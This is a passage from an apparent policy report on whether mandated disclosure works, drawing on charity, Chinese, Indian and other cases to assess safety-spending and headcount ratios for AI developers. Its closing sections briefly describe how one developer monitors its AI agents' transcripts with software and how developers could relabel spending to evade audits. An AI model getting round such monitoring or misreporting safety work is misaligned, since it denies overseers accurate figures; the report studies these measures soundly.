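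Charities therefore had good reason to care about how Charity Navigator scored overhead. Until 2016, they could get a perfect score only by reporting zero administrative spending, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charity Navigator Unveils Changes in Rating System*. Researchers had for years questioned such reports as implausible, yet Charity Navigator was rewarding them. It dropped the requirement that year and began averaging spending over three years.

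In September 2023 Charity Navigator (2023) removed the administrative and fundraising expense ratios from its scores, calling them outdated. The programme ratio seems to have stayed, so overhead still affects scores indirectly. According to *Improving Your Charity Navigator Rating*, a guide by the accounting firm Wegner CPAs, charities get no points for this ratio if programmes make up less than half of their spending. The 2013 letter defended a similar use of the ratio.

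The next major update, in spring 2026, added a tool for reporting results. According to Charity Navigator's *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026), charities label each result as a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement, and the tool calculates a cost per outcome. The cost should include direct and indirect spending, so reclassifying a manager who works on the programme wouldn't improve the figure. But charities supply the results themselves and may exaggerate them, as they did their programme ratios.

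No study appears to have tested whether charities invested more in training or computer systems after the 2013 letter or the 2023 change. Mayo (2021), in *Navigating the Notches*, used the 2016 change to measure how donors responded to ratings. She also checked whether unusually many charities scored just above the cut-off for an extra star, and used their tax returns to separate real changes in behaviour from manipulation.

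An experiment with 189 nonprofit directors suggests that moving away from financial ratios could weaken directors' oversight. Directors monitored their organisations less when they thought donors were weighing financial and non-financial performance together, according to the Telfer School of Management's *Getting to the bottom of financial disclosure issues in the not-for-profit sector*. More transparent reporting of expenses made them monitor more. Evaluators could therefore give the ratio less weight while regulators still required charities to publish detailed costs.

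Donors also use more specific information when they can get it. Since 2008, charities filing Form 990 have had to report whether anyone stole or misused their assets and, if so, explain what happened. Yetman and her colleagues found that donors reacted to these disclosures, though charities had argued that donors would never read so far into the form. Donors punished charities less for a theft if the charity explained it openly. About a fifth of the charities in the study left out the required explanation.

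## Spending thresholds in China and India

China and India set spending targets by law, unlike the informal overhead target that American donors set for charities, so neither country's policy is a pure disclosure rule. China offered a tax cut to firms that reported spending a large enough share of their sales on research. India required large firms to spend 2 percent of their profits on social causes or explain why they hadn't. Both cases are relevant to a safety ratio because a target can be attached to a published share later, as happened with South Korean airlines' safety investment when the ministry began using it to allocate routes.

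### China's tax cut for research

Under China's InnoCom programme, qualifying firms paid corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of the standard 25 percent. To qualify, a firm had to report research and development spending above a set share of its sales. Until 2008 the threshold was 5 percent for every firm. The government then changed it to 6 percent for firms with sales below 50 million yuan (about $8 million), 4 percent for those with sales of 50 to 200 million, and 3 percent for larger firms. Firms also needed enough graduates and high-tech products, and had to pass a special audit.

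A firm that crossed its threshold paid the lower rate on all its profits, so a small change in reported research could be worth a lot. Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan, spends 7 million on research and makes a taxable profit of 24 million. It needs to report 9 million of research to qualify. Ignoring application costs and other tax breaks, its choices look like this, in millions of yuan:

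| Choice | Reported research | Profit before tax | Tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below the threshold | 7 | 24 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Spend 2 million more on research | 9 | 22 | 3.3 | 18.7 |
| Spend 1 million more and relabel 1 million | 9 | 23 | 3.45 | 19.55 |
| Relabel 2 million of other costs | 9 | 24 | 3.6 | 20.4 |

The tax cut more than pays for the extra research. Relabelling is more profitable in the short run, but it risks punishment and brings none of the later benefits of research. A similar firm that started with only 3 million yuan of research would need another 6 million to reach the threshold. Actually spending that money would reduce its profit after tax to 15.3 million, so it would have a much stronger reason to relabel or stay out of the programme.

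*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending just above their threshold, a pattern economists call bunching. Small firms bunched only at 6 percent, medium-sized firms only at 4 percent and large firms only at 3 percent. Large foreign-owned firms had other tax breaks before 2008 and didn't bunch then, but they began bunching at 3 percent after losing those breaks. The tax cut almost certainly caused the bunching.

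Bunching alone doesn't show whether the firms did more research. To find out, Chen and colleagues used a feature of Chinese accounting rules, which classify research as an administrative expense, alongside items such as office salaries and travel. If a firm simply adds research, its other administrative costs should stay about the same. If it relabels, they should fall by the amount it moves. At each threshold, those other costs dropped sharply:

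| Firm size | Threshold (share of sales) | Rise in reported research, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs (share of sales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Medium | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Large | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

The rises are averages for firms close enough to the threshold to respond. The drops equal roughly a quarter to a third of the research firms had to report. They don't measure relabelling exactly, because firms on either side of a threshold differ in other ways, and some firms may have found real research they had previously recorded under another heading.

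Chen and colleagues therefore built a model of how firms choose between real research and relabelling, and fitted it to data on large firms, which do more than 80 percent of the research. They estimated that 24.2 percent of the research reported by firms that responded to the tax cut was relabelled. The share ranged from about 4 percent at the tenth percentile to 42 percent at the ninetieth. Firms that found it hardest to expand their research relabelled the most.

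But the programme also increased real research, though by less than the reported figures suggested. In the model, real research spending rose by 16.4 percent at the median firm that responded. Doubling that spending would raise a firm's productivity (how much it produces from given inputs) by an estimated 9 percent. Among all firms near enough to the threshold to be affected, including those that didn't take part, the programme raised productivity by an average of 0.8 percent. A separate estimate that did not rely on the model also showed a rise in productivity.

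Firms cheated on the spending half of the ratio, which depended on how they classified their own costs, but they do not seem to have manipulated their sales. Sales are hard to understate because China's value-added tax system keeps invoices from a firm's trading partners. Managers also may not have wanted to report lower sales, since sales counted towards their own evaluations.

Firms relabelled other spending as research under China's InnoCom programme even though each applicant faced an audit. Chen and colleagues think the audits discouraged worse relabelling, because inspectors could concentrate on the firms that applied. In their simulations, an ordinary tax credit for all research increased real research at a lower cost than InnoCom if firms relabelled little, but at a higher cost if they relabelled as much as they did under InnoCom. A disclosure mandate for frontier developers would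 cover only a few companies, which would be an advantage because an auditor could examine each one closely.

### India's 2 percent rule

Section 135 of India's Companies Act of 2013 took effect in April 2014. It applied to firms with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000) or with very large sales or net worth. These firms had to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), such as schools, health care or environmental projects, or explain why they had not. They also had to report each project. Ordinary business costs and employee benefits did not count, which ruled out some of the easiest ways to relabel existing spending as CSR.

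*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016; journal version 2018) examined reports from 53 of the largest Indian firms. About a third had spent 2 percent or more in the first year, and nearly all the others explained why they had not. The explanations were often thin. Some firms said, for example, that the rule was new or that good causes were hard to find in time.

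Spending still rose quickly. *When Private Firms Provide Public Goods* (Cramer, Gadenne and Pinardon-Touati, 2025) reports that total CSR spending roughly tripled after the law took effect, and that covered firms were spending an average of 2.3 percent of profit by 2019. Firms below the law's size thresholds hardly changed the share of profit they spent, so the law very probably caused the increase. *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2022) found that the share of covered firms spending essentially nothing fell from about 60 percent before the law to less than 20 percent afterwards. Firms' spending bunched around 2 percent of profit only once the rule was in force.

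Firms did not need an outside audit of their CSR spending, so some could have reported money they never spent. To test this, Chhaochharia and colleagues compared school enrolment in districts of the same state that were similarly urban but received different amounts of CSR money. Each additional million rupees of reported education spending was associated with 138 more pupils enrolled for a year. That is about 7,250 rupees per pupil, less than half of what state governments typically spent. Growing districts might have attracted both more CSR money and more pupils, but a second comparison, based on how profitable local firms had been before the law, gave similar results. Most of the reported money was therefore probably spent.

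The target did not determine where the money went. Cramer and colleagues found that almost 30 percent went to Maharashtra, a relatively rich state with 9 percent of India's population, partly because firms spent heavily near their headquarters. Firms also favoured causes close to their own line of business. That may have made the spending more efficient, but it also means two firms could meet the 2 percent target while doing very different amounts of good.

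### Firms that were already above 2 percent

The law appears to have had the opposite effect on some of the most generous firms. India's securities regulator had already required the 100 largest listed firms to disclose their CSR spending, which gave Dharmapala and Khanna figures from the year before the law took effect. They found complete figures for 55 profitable firms:

| Spending before the law | Firms | Average share of profit, 2014 → 2015 | Total spending (billion rupees) |
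|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% → 1.5% | 14.1 → 22.6 |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% → 2.2% | 16.4 → 13.0 |

Total spending rose by 16 percent. But the ten high spenders had provided more than half of the money before the law, and their cuts offset 40 percent of the increase at the other firms. If one or two developers did most of the AI industry's safety work, cuts by them could similarly offset increases at other developers.

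*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) found the same pattern over a longer period. *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023) reports that spending rose from 0.7 to 2.2 percent of profit at firms that were below 2 percent before the law, and fell from 10.8 to 3.6 percent at firms that were above it.

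Some of this fall would probably have happened anyway, because one large donation or a year of low profits can temporarily push a firm's spending above 2 percent. Chhaochharia and colleagues think this explains the apparent drop among the highest spenders, who still spent more than 2 percent.

Dharmapala and Khanna tested a version of this explanation. If all firms were drifting back towards the typical share of about 1 percent, those that started between 1 and 2 percent should have cut their spending, but they raised it. Some of the ten high spenders may still have been returning to their own normal levels after an exceptional year.

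Rajgopal and Tantri's comparison is more convincing because it includes high spenders that were too small for the law to cover. Tantri notes that these firms also cut their spending sharply, which suggests that much of the drop from 10.8 to 3.6 percent had other causes. But the covered firms cut theirs by more, and the additional fall, about 30 percent of their average spending before the law, is a better estimate of the law's effect, although the smaller firms may not be a perfect comparison.

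Tantri reports that total CSR spending rose by 82 percent under the law, and the other studies also found an increase. Only firms that already spent heavily cut back. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022) says the law reduced total spending, but this is almost certainly wrong.

The former high spenders may have cut their CSR spending because generosity no longer set them apart. In an example from Dharmapala and Khanna, a firm that gives 4 percent stands out when its rivals give nothing. Once the rivals give 2 percent, it might have to give 8 percent to stand out as much, and may decide this isn't worth the cost. One executive told researchers that giving had once built the company's reputation but was now "just about legal compliance", according to Columbia Business School. The former high spenders also increased their advertising spending by about as much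 as they cut their CSR spending, which fits this explanation. Firms may also have come to see 2 percent as normal.

Some high spenders stayed above the minimum, however. Cramer and colleagues found that 19.5 percent of firms still spent more than 2.5 percent of profit on average from 2015 to 2019. For AI, the risk that high spenders will cut back is greatest if a government sets a low floor. A 5 percent floor could give a developer already spending 10 percent a reason to spend less, but few developers are likely to be above the one-third that Bengio and colleagues called for.

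India later moved from letting firms explain a shortfall towards forcing them to spend. In July 2019 the finance minister announced that breaking the CSR rules would become a criminal offence, then reversed the decision in August. But a 2019 amendment required firms to transfer to a government fund any money they had not spent within a set period, and the government has since fined firms for non-compliance. The studies mostly use data from before these changes, so they show that firms moved towards 2 percent even when they could legally spend less and explain why.

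### How to detect each effect

Relabelling and convergence can produce the same reported number. A firm at exactly 2 percent may have reached it by moving existing costs into the category, actually spending more, or cutting back from 4 percent. A single year's figures don't show which of these happened.

Relabelling other costs as safety spending reduces the spending reported in related categories. If an AI developer's safety spending rose by $200 million while its spending on general research or customer support fell by the same amount, an auditor should check whether the same people were still doing the same work. The developer might have reassigned them, so the auditor would also need job records or evidence of what the work produced. Bunching at a threshold would be less useful as evidence than in China, because there are too few frontier developers to form a clear pattern.

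To detect convergence, researchers need each company's spending figures from before the target existed, since an industry total can rise while the most careful companies cut back. They need several years of these figures to distinguish a lasting cut from a return to normal after a year of unusually high spending. Ideally, they would also compare these companies with high spenders that the target doesn't cover. A government considering a minimum safety share would therefore learn more about its effects if developers had already published comparable figures for a few years.

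## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Published figures changed under most of these policies, but the activity they described often changed less, and researchers could seldom tell whether harm fell. The table adds two more policies: restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles and the British law on gender pay gaps. It omits OpenAI's compute pledge because the company never published how much compute it delivered. The last column rates how well the research separates a policy's effect from other changes at the time.

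| Case | What companies reported | Who checked it | Who acted on it | Did the figure move? | Did the activity move? | Did harm fall? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security budgets, South Korea | Spending and staff | Ministry, for a sample | Journalists, some companies | Up, in step with IT spending | Up, but perhaps not because of disclosure | Unknown | Weak |
| Airline safety, South Korea | Spending by category | Expert committee | Ministry, when awarding routes | Up sharply | Partly | Too few accidents to tell | Weak |
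| Nursing homes, US | Staff hours per resident | Nobody reliably, then payroll records | Patients, federal agency | Up | Up, probably by less | Unclear | Moderate |
| Content moderators, EU | Headcount by language | European Commission | European Commission | Down at X, unclear elsewhere | Down at X | Unknown | Weak |
| Toxic releases, US | Pounds released | EPA, mainly by comparing reports | Investors, journalists | Down 43% in eleven years | Down, by less | Health effects unknown | Moderate |
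| Mine safety, US | Violations, orders, deaths | Government inspectors | Investors | Citations down 11% | Yes | Injuries down 13% | Fairly strong |
| Charity overhead, US | Share of spending | Auditors, for some | Donors | Kept low, partly by misreporting | Some underinvestment | Unknown | Strong on misreporting only |
| Research tax cut, China | Research as a share of sales, to the government only | Special audit | Tax authority | Up | Up, by less | Not applicable; productivity rose | Strong |
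| Social spending, India | Share of profit | No outside audit required | Companies, to meet the target | Up overall, down at high spenders | Mostly | Not applicable; school enrolment rose | Fairly strong |
| Restaurant grades, Los Angeles | Inspection grade | County inspectors | Diners | Up | Unclear | Not shown | Strong on sales, weak on illness |
| Pay gaps, Britain | Gap between men's and women's pay | Regulator, for failure to publish | Possibly staff and the public | Barely | Gap narrowed by 19% | Not applicable; men's pay slowed | Strong |

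Only the mine law has good evidence that disclosure reduced harm.

### Inputs and outcomes

Disclosing outcomes generally worked better than disclosing inputs. Real improvements probably followed both American laws that required the publication of harm or something close to it, while no input figure, whether for security budgets, airline spending or moderators, has been convincingly linked to a gain in safety. Part of this contrast arises because researchers can count injured miners but not the hacks that a security team prevented.

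India's spending rule fits this explanation worst. It measured only an input, but most of the money was probably spent, and school enrolment rose where firms reported spending more.

### Who keeps the record

The case for independent records is stronger because some of the evidence compares two records of the same activity. Payroll data showed lower staffing than nursing homes reported on their own forms. For some chemicals, air monitors showed smaller drops in pollution than factories reported.

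Restaurant grades fit poorly with the other cases because county inspectors award them, so a restaurant can't improve its grade by changing how it keeps its books. Los Angeles's grades were also the best-known success in the field for years, mainly because of one study.

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* combined the county's inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' sales tax records and hospital admissions across California. Before restaurants had to post grades, their hygiene scores made no difference to their revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003.

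Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie used the hospital data to tell these apart. They estimated that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, a drop that more lenient inspections could not have caused.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined this result using hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and reports of laboratory-confirmed illness. It found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit southern California just before grading began. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. The original study's data began in 1995, too late to show the whole outbreak, so the study credited the grades with a decline that was already under way.

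Los Angeles began grading restaurants in 1998, and its salmonella rate fell by 20 percent that year. In neighboring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants, the rate fell by 41 percent. Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades that year, and found the same apparent benefit.

Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's statistical model. The model used other digestive disorders as a second comparison and assumed that they followed the same trend as foodborne illness outside Los Angeles, but one was rising while the other fell. When Ho and colleagues allowed for separate trends and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the estimated effect shrank from a fall of about 24 percent to almost nothing.

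Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a published reply. They wrote that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. The outbreak is a better explanation, because salmonella in Orange County was already falling in 1996, two years before Los Angeles restaurants began posting grades.

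This doesn't prove that the grades had no effect on illness. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper that better methods could miss even a substantial effect. They also did not retest the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But without the illness result, there is much less reason to rule out lenient inspectors as an explanation for the scores. Keeping a record independently of the company makes it harder for the company to distort a figure, but whoever keeps the record can still distort it.

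### What a strict definition can't prevent

Loose definitions made figures easy to inflate, as with charities' salaries and airlines' aircraft. A strict definition should therefore tie the figure more closely to the activity it is meant to measure. Pay-gap reporting fits this explanation worst, because its formula is clear, yet the gap can still close in a way that many supporters of the law would not have wanted.

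Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the difference between men's and women's hourly pay as a percentage of men's pay. Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, compared firms just above and just below that size from 2013 to 2021. They estimated that the law narrowed the gap at the covered firms by 19 percent, from a base of £2.60 an hour. The gap narrowed because men's pay grew more slowly, as their bonuses grew less and they got fewer promotions.

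The result was similar in Denmark, where a 2006 law required firms to produce pay statistics for men and women. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap narrowed by 13 percent, again mainly because men's pay grew more slowly.

Suppose that men at a firm earn £20 an hour on average and women £17.40, a gap of 13 percent. If the law leaves men's pay 49 pence lower than it would otherwise have been, the gap falls to 10.8 percent. This is still a gain for equality, even though women's pay hasn't risen. KT's security staffing ratio similarly rose when its IT workforce shrank.

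The British figures are also misleading, but they understate the law's effect, whereas the toxic-release totals overstate it. The average published median gap was 12 percent in the first year and stayed between 12 and 13 percent afterwards, so anyone reading only the official website would conclude that the law had achieved nothing. But the website covers about 10,500 firms, many far larger than those in the study, and their gaps might have widened without the law.

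### Readers who can act

Mining companies' investors had money at stake and could sell their shares. Financial institutions made about half of the downloads of urgent mine-safety notices, and the news media made another 26 percent, according to *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019), a review of research on companies' social and environmental reporting.

Publicity may matter for pay gaps too. In Austria, where firms only had to produce internal reports, *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2023) found no effect on pay and ruled out a narrowing of the gap by more than 0.4 percentage points. In Britain, firms with larger published gaps did worse in surveys of their reputation among women and employees. Firms that had spent more on advertising, and so presumably cared more about their image, also seemed to respond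 more. Blundell and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Denmark is a reason for caution, because the gap narrowed there even though firms gave the figures to their employees rather than the public.

Disclosure may have worked partly by informing managers. Only a third of 855 private and nonprofit employers surveyed before the British law had ever calculated their pay gap. Having to calculate it could have prompted some of them to act before anyone outside saw the figure.

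Charities are the worst fit for the idea that disclosure works if readers respond. Donors noticed overhead ratios, understood them and changed their giving, but this encouraged charities to underreport their costs and perhaps to neglect computers and training. The European Commission had far more power than any donor, yet X kept cutting its moderators after the Commission demanded documents. Disclosure needs readers who want the right thing and are able to act, and even then the company may decide to put up with the pressure.

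### Rewards for reaching a level

Spending and staffing figures changed quickly when policies set targets for them. China's tax cut and India's spending rule both raised real spending, and nursing homes reported fewer days without a registered nurse once such days could lower their star ratings. But the same policies also led firms to relabel costs or aim for the minimum, and led some of India's most generous firms to cut back.

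The mine law is the main exception, since injuries fell even though it set no target and paid no reward. But investors could lose money on a dangerous mine, whereas a low number of Latvian-speaking moderators posed much less financial risk to them.

These explanations are hard to separate because the mine law case combined published outcomes, records kept by inspectors, fairly strict definitions and investors who had reason to care. Any one of these might have been essential or made no difference. The evidence is strongest for independent records because researchers can test them within a single industry, but those tests mostly show whether the figures are accurate, not whether safety improved.

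### What the general reviews conclude

The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar gives the harshest verdict, writing in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The argument grew out of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, a long survey that covers information for consumers, borrowers and patients, along with contract terms and notices of constitutional rights. The survey attributes the failure to the politics that make such laws attractive, companies' incentives when they carry them out, and people's limited ability to use the information.

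Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is persuasive about the terms that people click through without reading, but it applies less well to mining companies, whose investors employ people to read filings. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* also objects that they overreach by ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work.

Fung and colleagues agree that disclosure policies are often ineffective or counterproductive, but they think good design can make a difference. They say a policy must, among other things, be accurate and keep ahead of companies' search for loopholes, and the cases support both conditions. However, the evidence for restaurant grading, their model of a successful policy, has weakened since they wrote. According to Ho and colleagues, Fung and colleagues relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence for this example. The revenue findings still support their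 judgement that diners used the grades when making decisions, but the claim that fewer people fell ill no longer has good support.

Christensen and colleagues also reach a conditional conclusion, but they put more weight on enforcement. Many companies ignore disclosure rules or satisfy them with vague language. One study they cite found that companies left out 72 percent of the environmental penalties that American securities rules required them to report. In another, more than 1,300 companies had to say whether their products contained minerals that finance armed conflict. About 80 percent couldn't tell, and only 1 percent were certain that theirs did not.

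More specific rules make evasion easier to detect but suit fewer kinds of company. According to the review, social and environmental standards are therefore likely to work best within a single industry. The review describes parts of its analysis as speculative, partly because few studies separate the effects of reporting from the effects of the activities companies report.

These cases support the conditional verdicts better than Ben-Shahar's blanket claim of failure, which is hard to reconcile with the mine study or the British pay gap results. But neither result justifies expecting a new mandate to succeed, since most of the other policies produced better figures without clear evidence of better outcomes.

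### Which policies researchers study

Researchers tend to study policies that produce good data. Mines and nursing homes had government inspectors and detailed records long before anyone tried to measure the effect of disclosure. Laws that produced few records may have failed or succeeded without anyone finding out.

Striking successes also attract attention. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after the Los Angeles study appeared in 2003, and Ho and colleagues found the illness result cited in 61 percent of the policy debates they identified. Yet nobody re-examined that result for almost 15 years. Ho's team did so only after using it to plan a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, when they couldn't understand why the original study had detected an effect so easily. Other well-known successes might also look weaker under similar scrutiny.

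A different kind of selection could make disclosure look worse than it is. Weil, Graham and Fung observe in *Targeting Transparency* that governments turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. If so, governments often use it on problems that other policies couldn't solve, and a poor record partly reflects how hard those problems are.

Another difficulty is that disclosure laws often follow a scandal or disaster, after which companies may become more careful whatever the law requires. Los Angeles voted for restaurant grades a month after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. The Bhopal gas leak led to the toxic-release inventory, and the explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine led to the mine filings.

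Governments also tend to respond with several reforms at once, which makes the effect of disclosure hard to isolate. The EU introduced disclosure of moderator counts alongside audits and large fines, and new air-pollution standards followed soon after the toxic-release inventory. A comparison group can partly separate these effects, so the studies of mines and British pay are more convincing than the South Korean totals.

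Christensen and colleagues note that studies of voluntary disclosure often find benefits, while studies of mandates find fewer or none for investors. Companies that expect to gain from publishing are more likely to volunteer, so their results may not apply to companies that are forced to publish by law.

It is also unclear how much difference it makes to require disclosure. Some cities in Los Angeles County let restaurants choose whether to display their grades, and Jin and Leslie found that hygiene scores there rose almost as much as where display was compulsory. Those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon, and they already had an official grade in a standard format. In Britain, by contrast, where only employers with at least 250 employees must publish their pay gaps, fewer than 600 smaller firms do so each year, less than 0.1 percent of all such firms.

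## What a safety ratio or headcount would show at an AI developer

The same AI developer could truthfully report that 3 percent or 16 percent of its staff work on safety, depending on whom it counts. In a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, 150 of the 1,000 researchers study safety, which is 3 percent of all staff. Another 400 employees deal with harmful content and misuse by customers, and 250 protect the company's computers and models from intruders. Including these two groups raises the share to 16 percent.

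| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of 5,000 staff | Share if staff grow to 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers only | 150 | 3% | 1.9% |
| Safety researchers, content and misuse staff | 550 | 11% | 6.9% |
| All of these and security staff | 800 | 16% | 10% |

Each definition is defensible. The safety researchers do the work most likely to keep future models under control. The misuse staff stop people from harming others with today's models. The security staff make it harder for someone to steal a model and remove its safeguards. The ratio depends as much on the total used as on which staff are counted. The 150 safety researchers are 15 percent of all researchers, so the narrowest definition of safety staff can produce nearly the highest ratio.

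The last column shows what happens if the company hires 3,000 salespeople. Its safety share falls from 3 to 1.9 percent, although the same 150 people are doing the same work. This could easily happen at a real developer, given the shift towards sales in the job advertisements that Epoch AI collected. Dividing by the number of researchers instead would keep the ratio at 15 percent. But the company could then raise it to 20 percent by retitling 250 of its other researchers as engineers.

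A plain headcount doesn't require choosing a total to divide by, but it makes large companies look better. Suppose a rival has 12,000 employees and 300 safety researchers. Its safety share is only 2.5 percent, but it has twice as many people working on safety. For research, the headcount is probably the better guide, because inventing a method for detecting deception in a model takes about the same amount of work however many customers the company has. Policing misuse takes more people as the number of customers grows, so a ratio makes more sense for that work.

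Both measures are most useful for spotting extremes. xAI, which reportedly had two or three safety staff, would not have a large safety team under any reasonable definition. If the invented company's 150 safety researchers fell to 90 a year later under the same definition, readers would have good reason to ask why.

### Salaries and computing

Suppose the same company spends $10 billion a year, including $250 million on safety, and divides the money like this:

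| | Whole company | Safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $2.5 billion | $150 million | 6% |
| Compute | $7 billion | $100 million | 1.4% |
| Everything else | $0.5 billion | – | – |
| Total | $10 billion | $250 million | 2.5% |

The company's safety work relies more on people than the rest of its business does, so safety's share of pay is more than four times its share of compute. If the company then reclassified $1 billion of its existing model training as safety, its reported safety spending would rise to $1.25 billion, or 12.5 percent of the total, without any change in the training itself.

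Unlike other developers, Anthropic has disclosed a partial figure for its safety share. In September 2026 it estimated that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That week may not be typical, because a large training run can start or finish within a week. The research and development total also excludes compute used to serve customers. Gan notes that, according to its 2026 accounts, one frontier developer spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers. If a developer spent exactly 73 percent of its compute budget on research and 6 percent of that on safety, safety would take about 4.4 percent of the whole budget.

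Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute does not directly show the company's total safety effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The caveat is fair, and the invented company's accounts show the same pattern, but it also makes a low share easy to excuse.

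Compute is still easier to verify than most other measures. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can count chips and the hours they ran, but finding out what the chips were doing, and why, is much harder.

Safety might be a small share of a developer's compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for audited compute reports, gives an invented example in which 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to software that checks customers' use for misuse. Safety's share of all compute is 4 percent if only the other research counts and 8 percent if the misuse checks count too. The other research is 5.9 percent of research compute. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing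 measures could limit errors to about 6 percent even at a company trying hard to evade the rules. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire 4 percent for other research that a safety ratio would report.

### Training that makes a model both safer and more useful

A developer could relabel the $1 billion of training as safety spending without lying. Developers train models on people's judgments of which answers are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes models follow instructions more reliably, which pleases customers and also makes some accidents less likely, so a developer could sincerely count all or none of the training as safety.

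In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models a general ability score based on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely scores on safety tests tracked it. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment. The average correlation between the ability tests themselves was lower, at 67.5 percent. A developer could therefore improve its alignment score just by training a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains in ability as progress on safety.

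The results come from models that are now old and concern test scores, not budgets. A close correlation also doesn't prove that a particular training project had no safety value. But if researchers could not separate the two kinds of progress using test results, accountants are unlikely to be able to do so using invoices.

*Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 paper, argues that some alignment techniques reduce the risk of misalignment but plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they give people finer control over a model's behaviour, and some of those people may want to do harm. A safety ratio would count all spending on such a technique as safety spending.

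Researchers also disagree about which topics count as AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics and found that some topics appeared mostly in one or the other. Studies of a model's inner workings fell under safety, while effects on workers and the environment featured far more in ethics. Under a definition drawn from the safety literature, a developer might spend heavily on preventing unfair treatment by hiring software and have little of that money count as safety spending.

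In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define capability research so that companies can't easily evade the definition by relabeling their work. The definition is meant to support limits on this research, so they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. Dean and Larsen similarly count work with any benefit for capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety.

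A strict rule like this would stop the hypothetical company from counting its $1 billion of training as safety spending. But it would also exclude real safety work that also makes a model more reliable, so developers might choose projects with no commercial use over more valuable ones that have some. A looser rule would include that work but let the company count the training. The company could defend reporting either 2.5 or 12.5 percent, and only the rules could make it and its rivals calculate the figure the same way.

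### Safety work outside the safety team

Many engineers do some safety work without belonging to a safety team. Suppose 600 of the company's product engineers each spend a tenth of their time on it, the equivalent of 60 full-time staff. Adding them to the 150 people on safety teams gives 210, or 4.2 percent of staff. Counting working time is fairer than counting only safety teams, but it relies on estimates like those charities often made from memory once a year.

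Counting only the staff in dedicated safety teams would reward companies for reorganising. If a developer moved 60 safety engineers from its product teams into a central safety department that already had 150 people, its published headcount would rise by 40 percent. The engineers might then find fewer problems, because they would no longer see each product being built.

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, make up a growing part of the workforce but don't appear in headcounts. Anthropic estimates that its own models now lead 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026). The share was below 1 percent in February 2026, according to IT之家. Anthropic also relies mostly on software to monitor its agents. The software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes roughly 50 of them to people, so the number of human reviewers would show very little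 about how closely the company watches its agents.

AI agents can also do safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two of the researchers had spent seven days working on earlier methods and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. At the invented company, this work would raise reported safety spending by 0.007 percent and leave the headcount unchanged.

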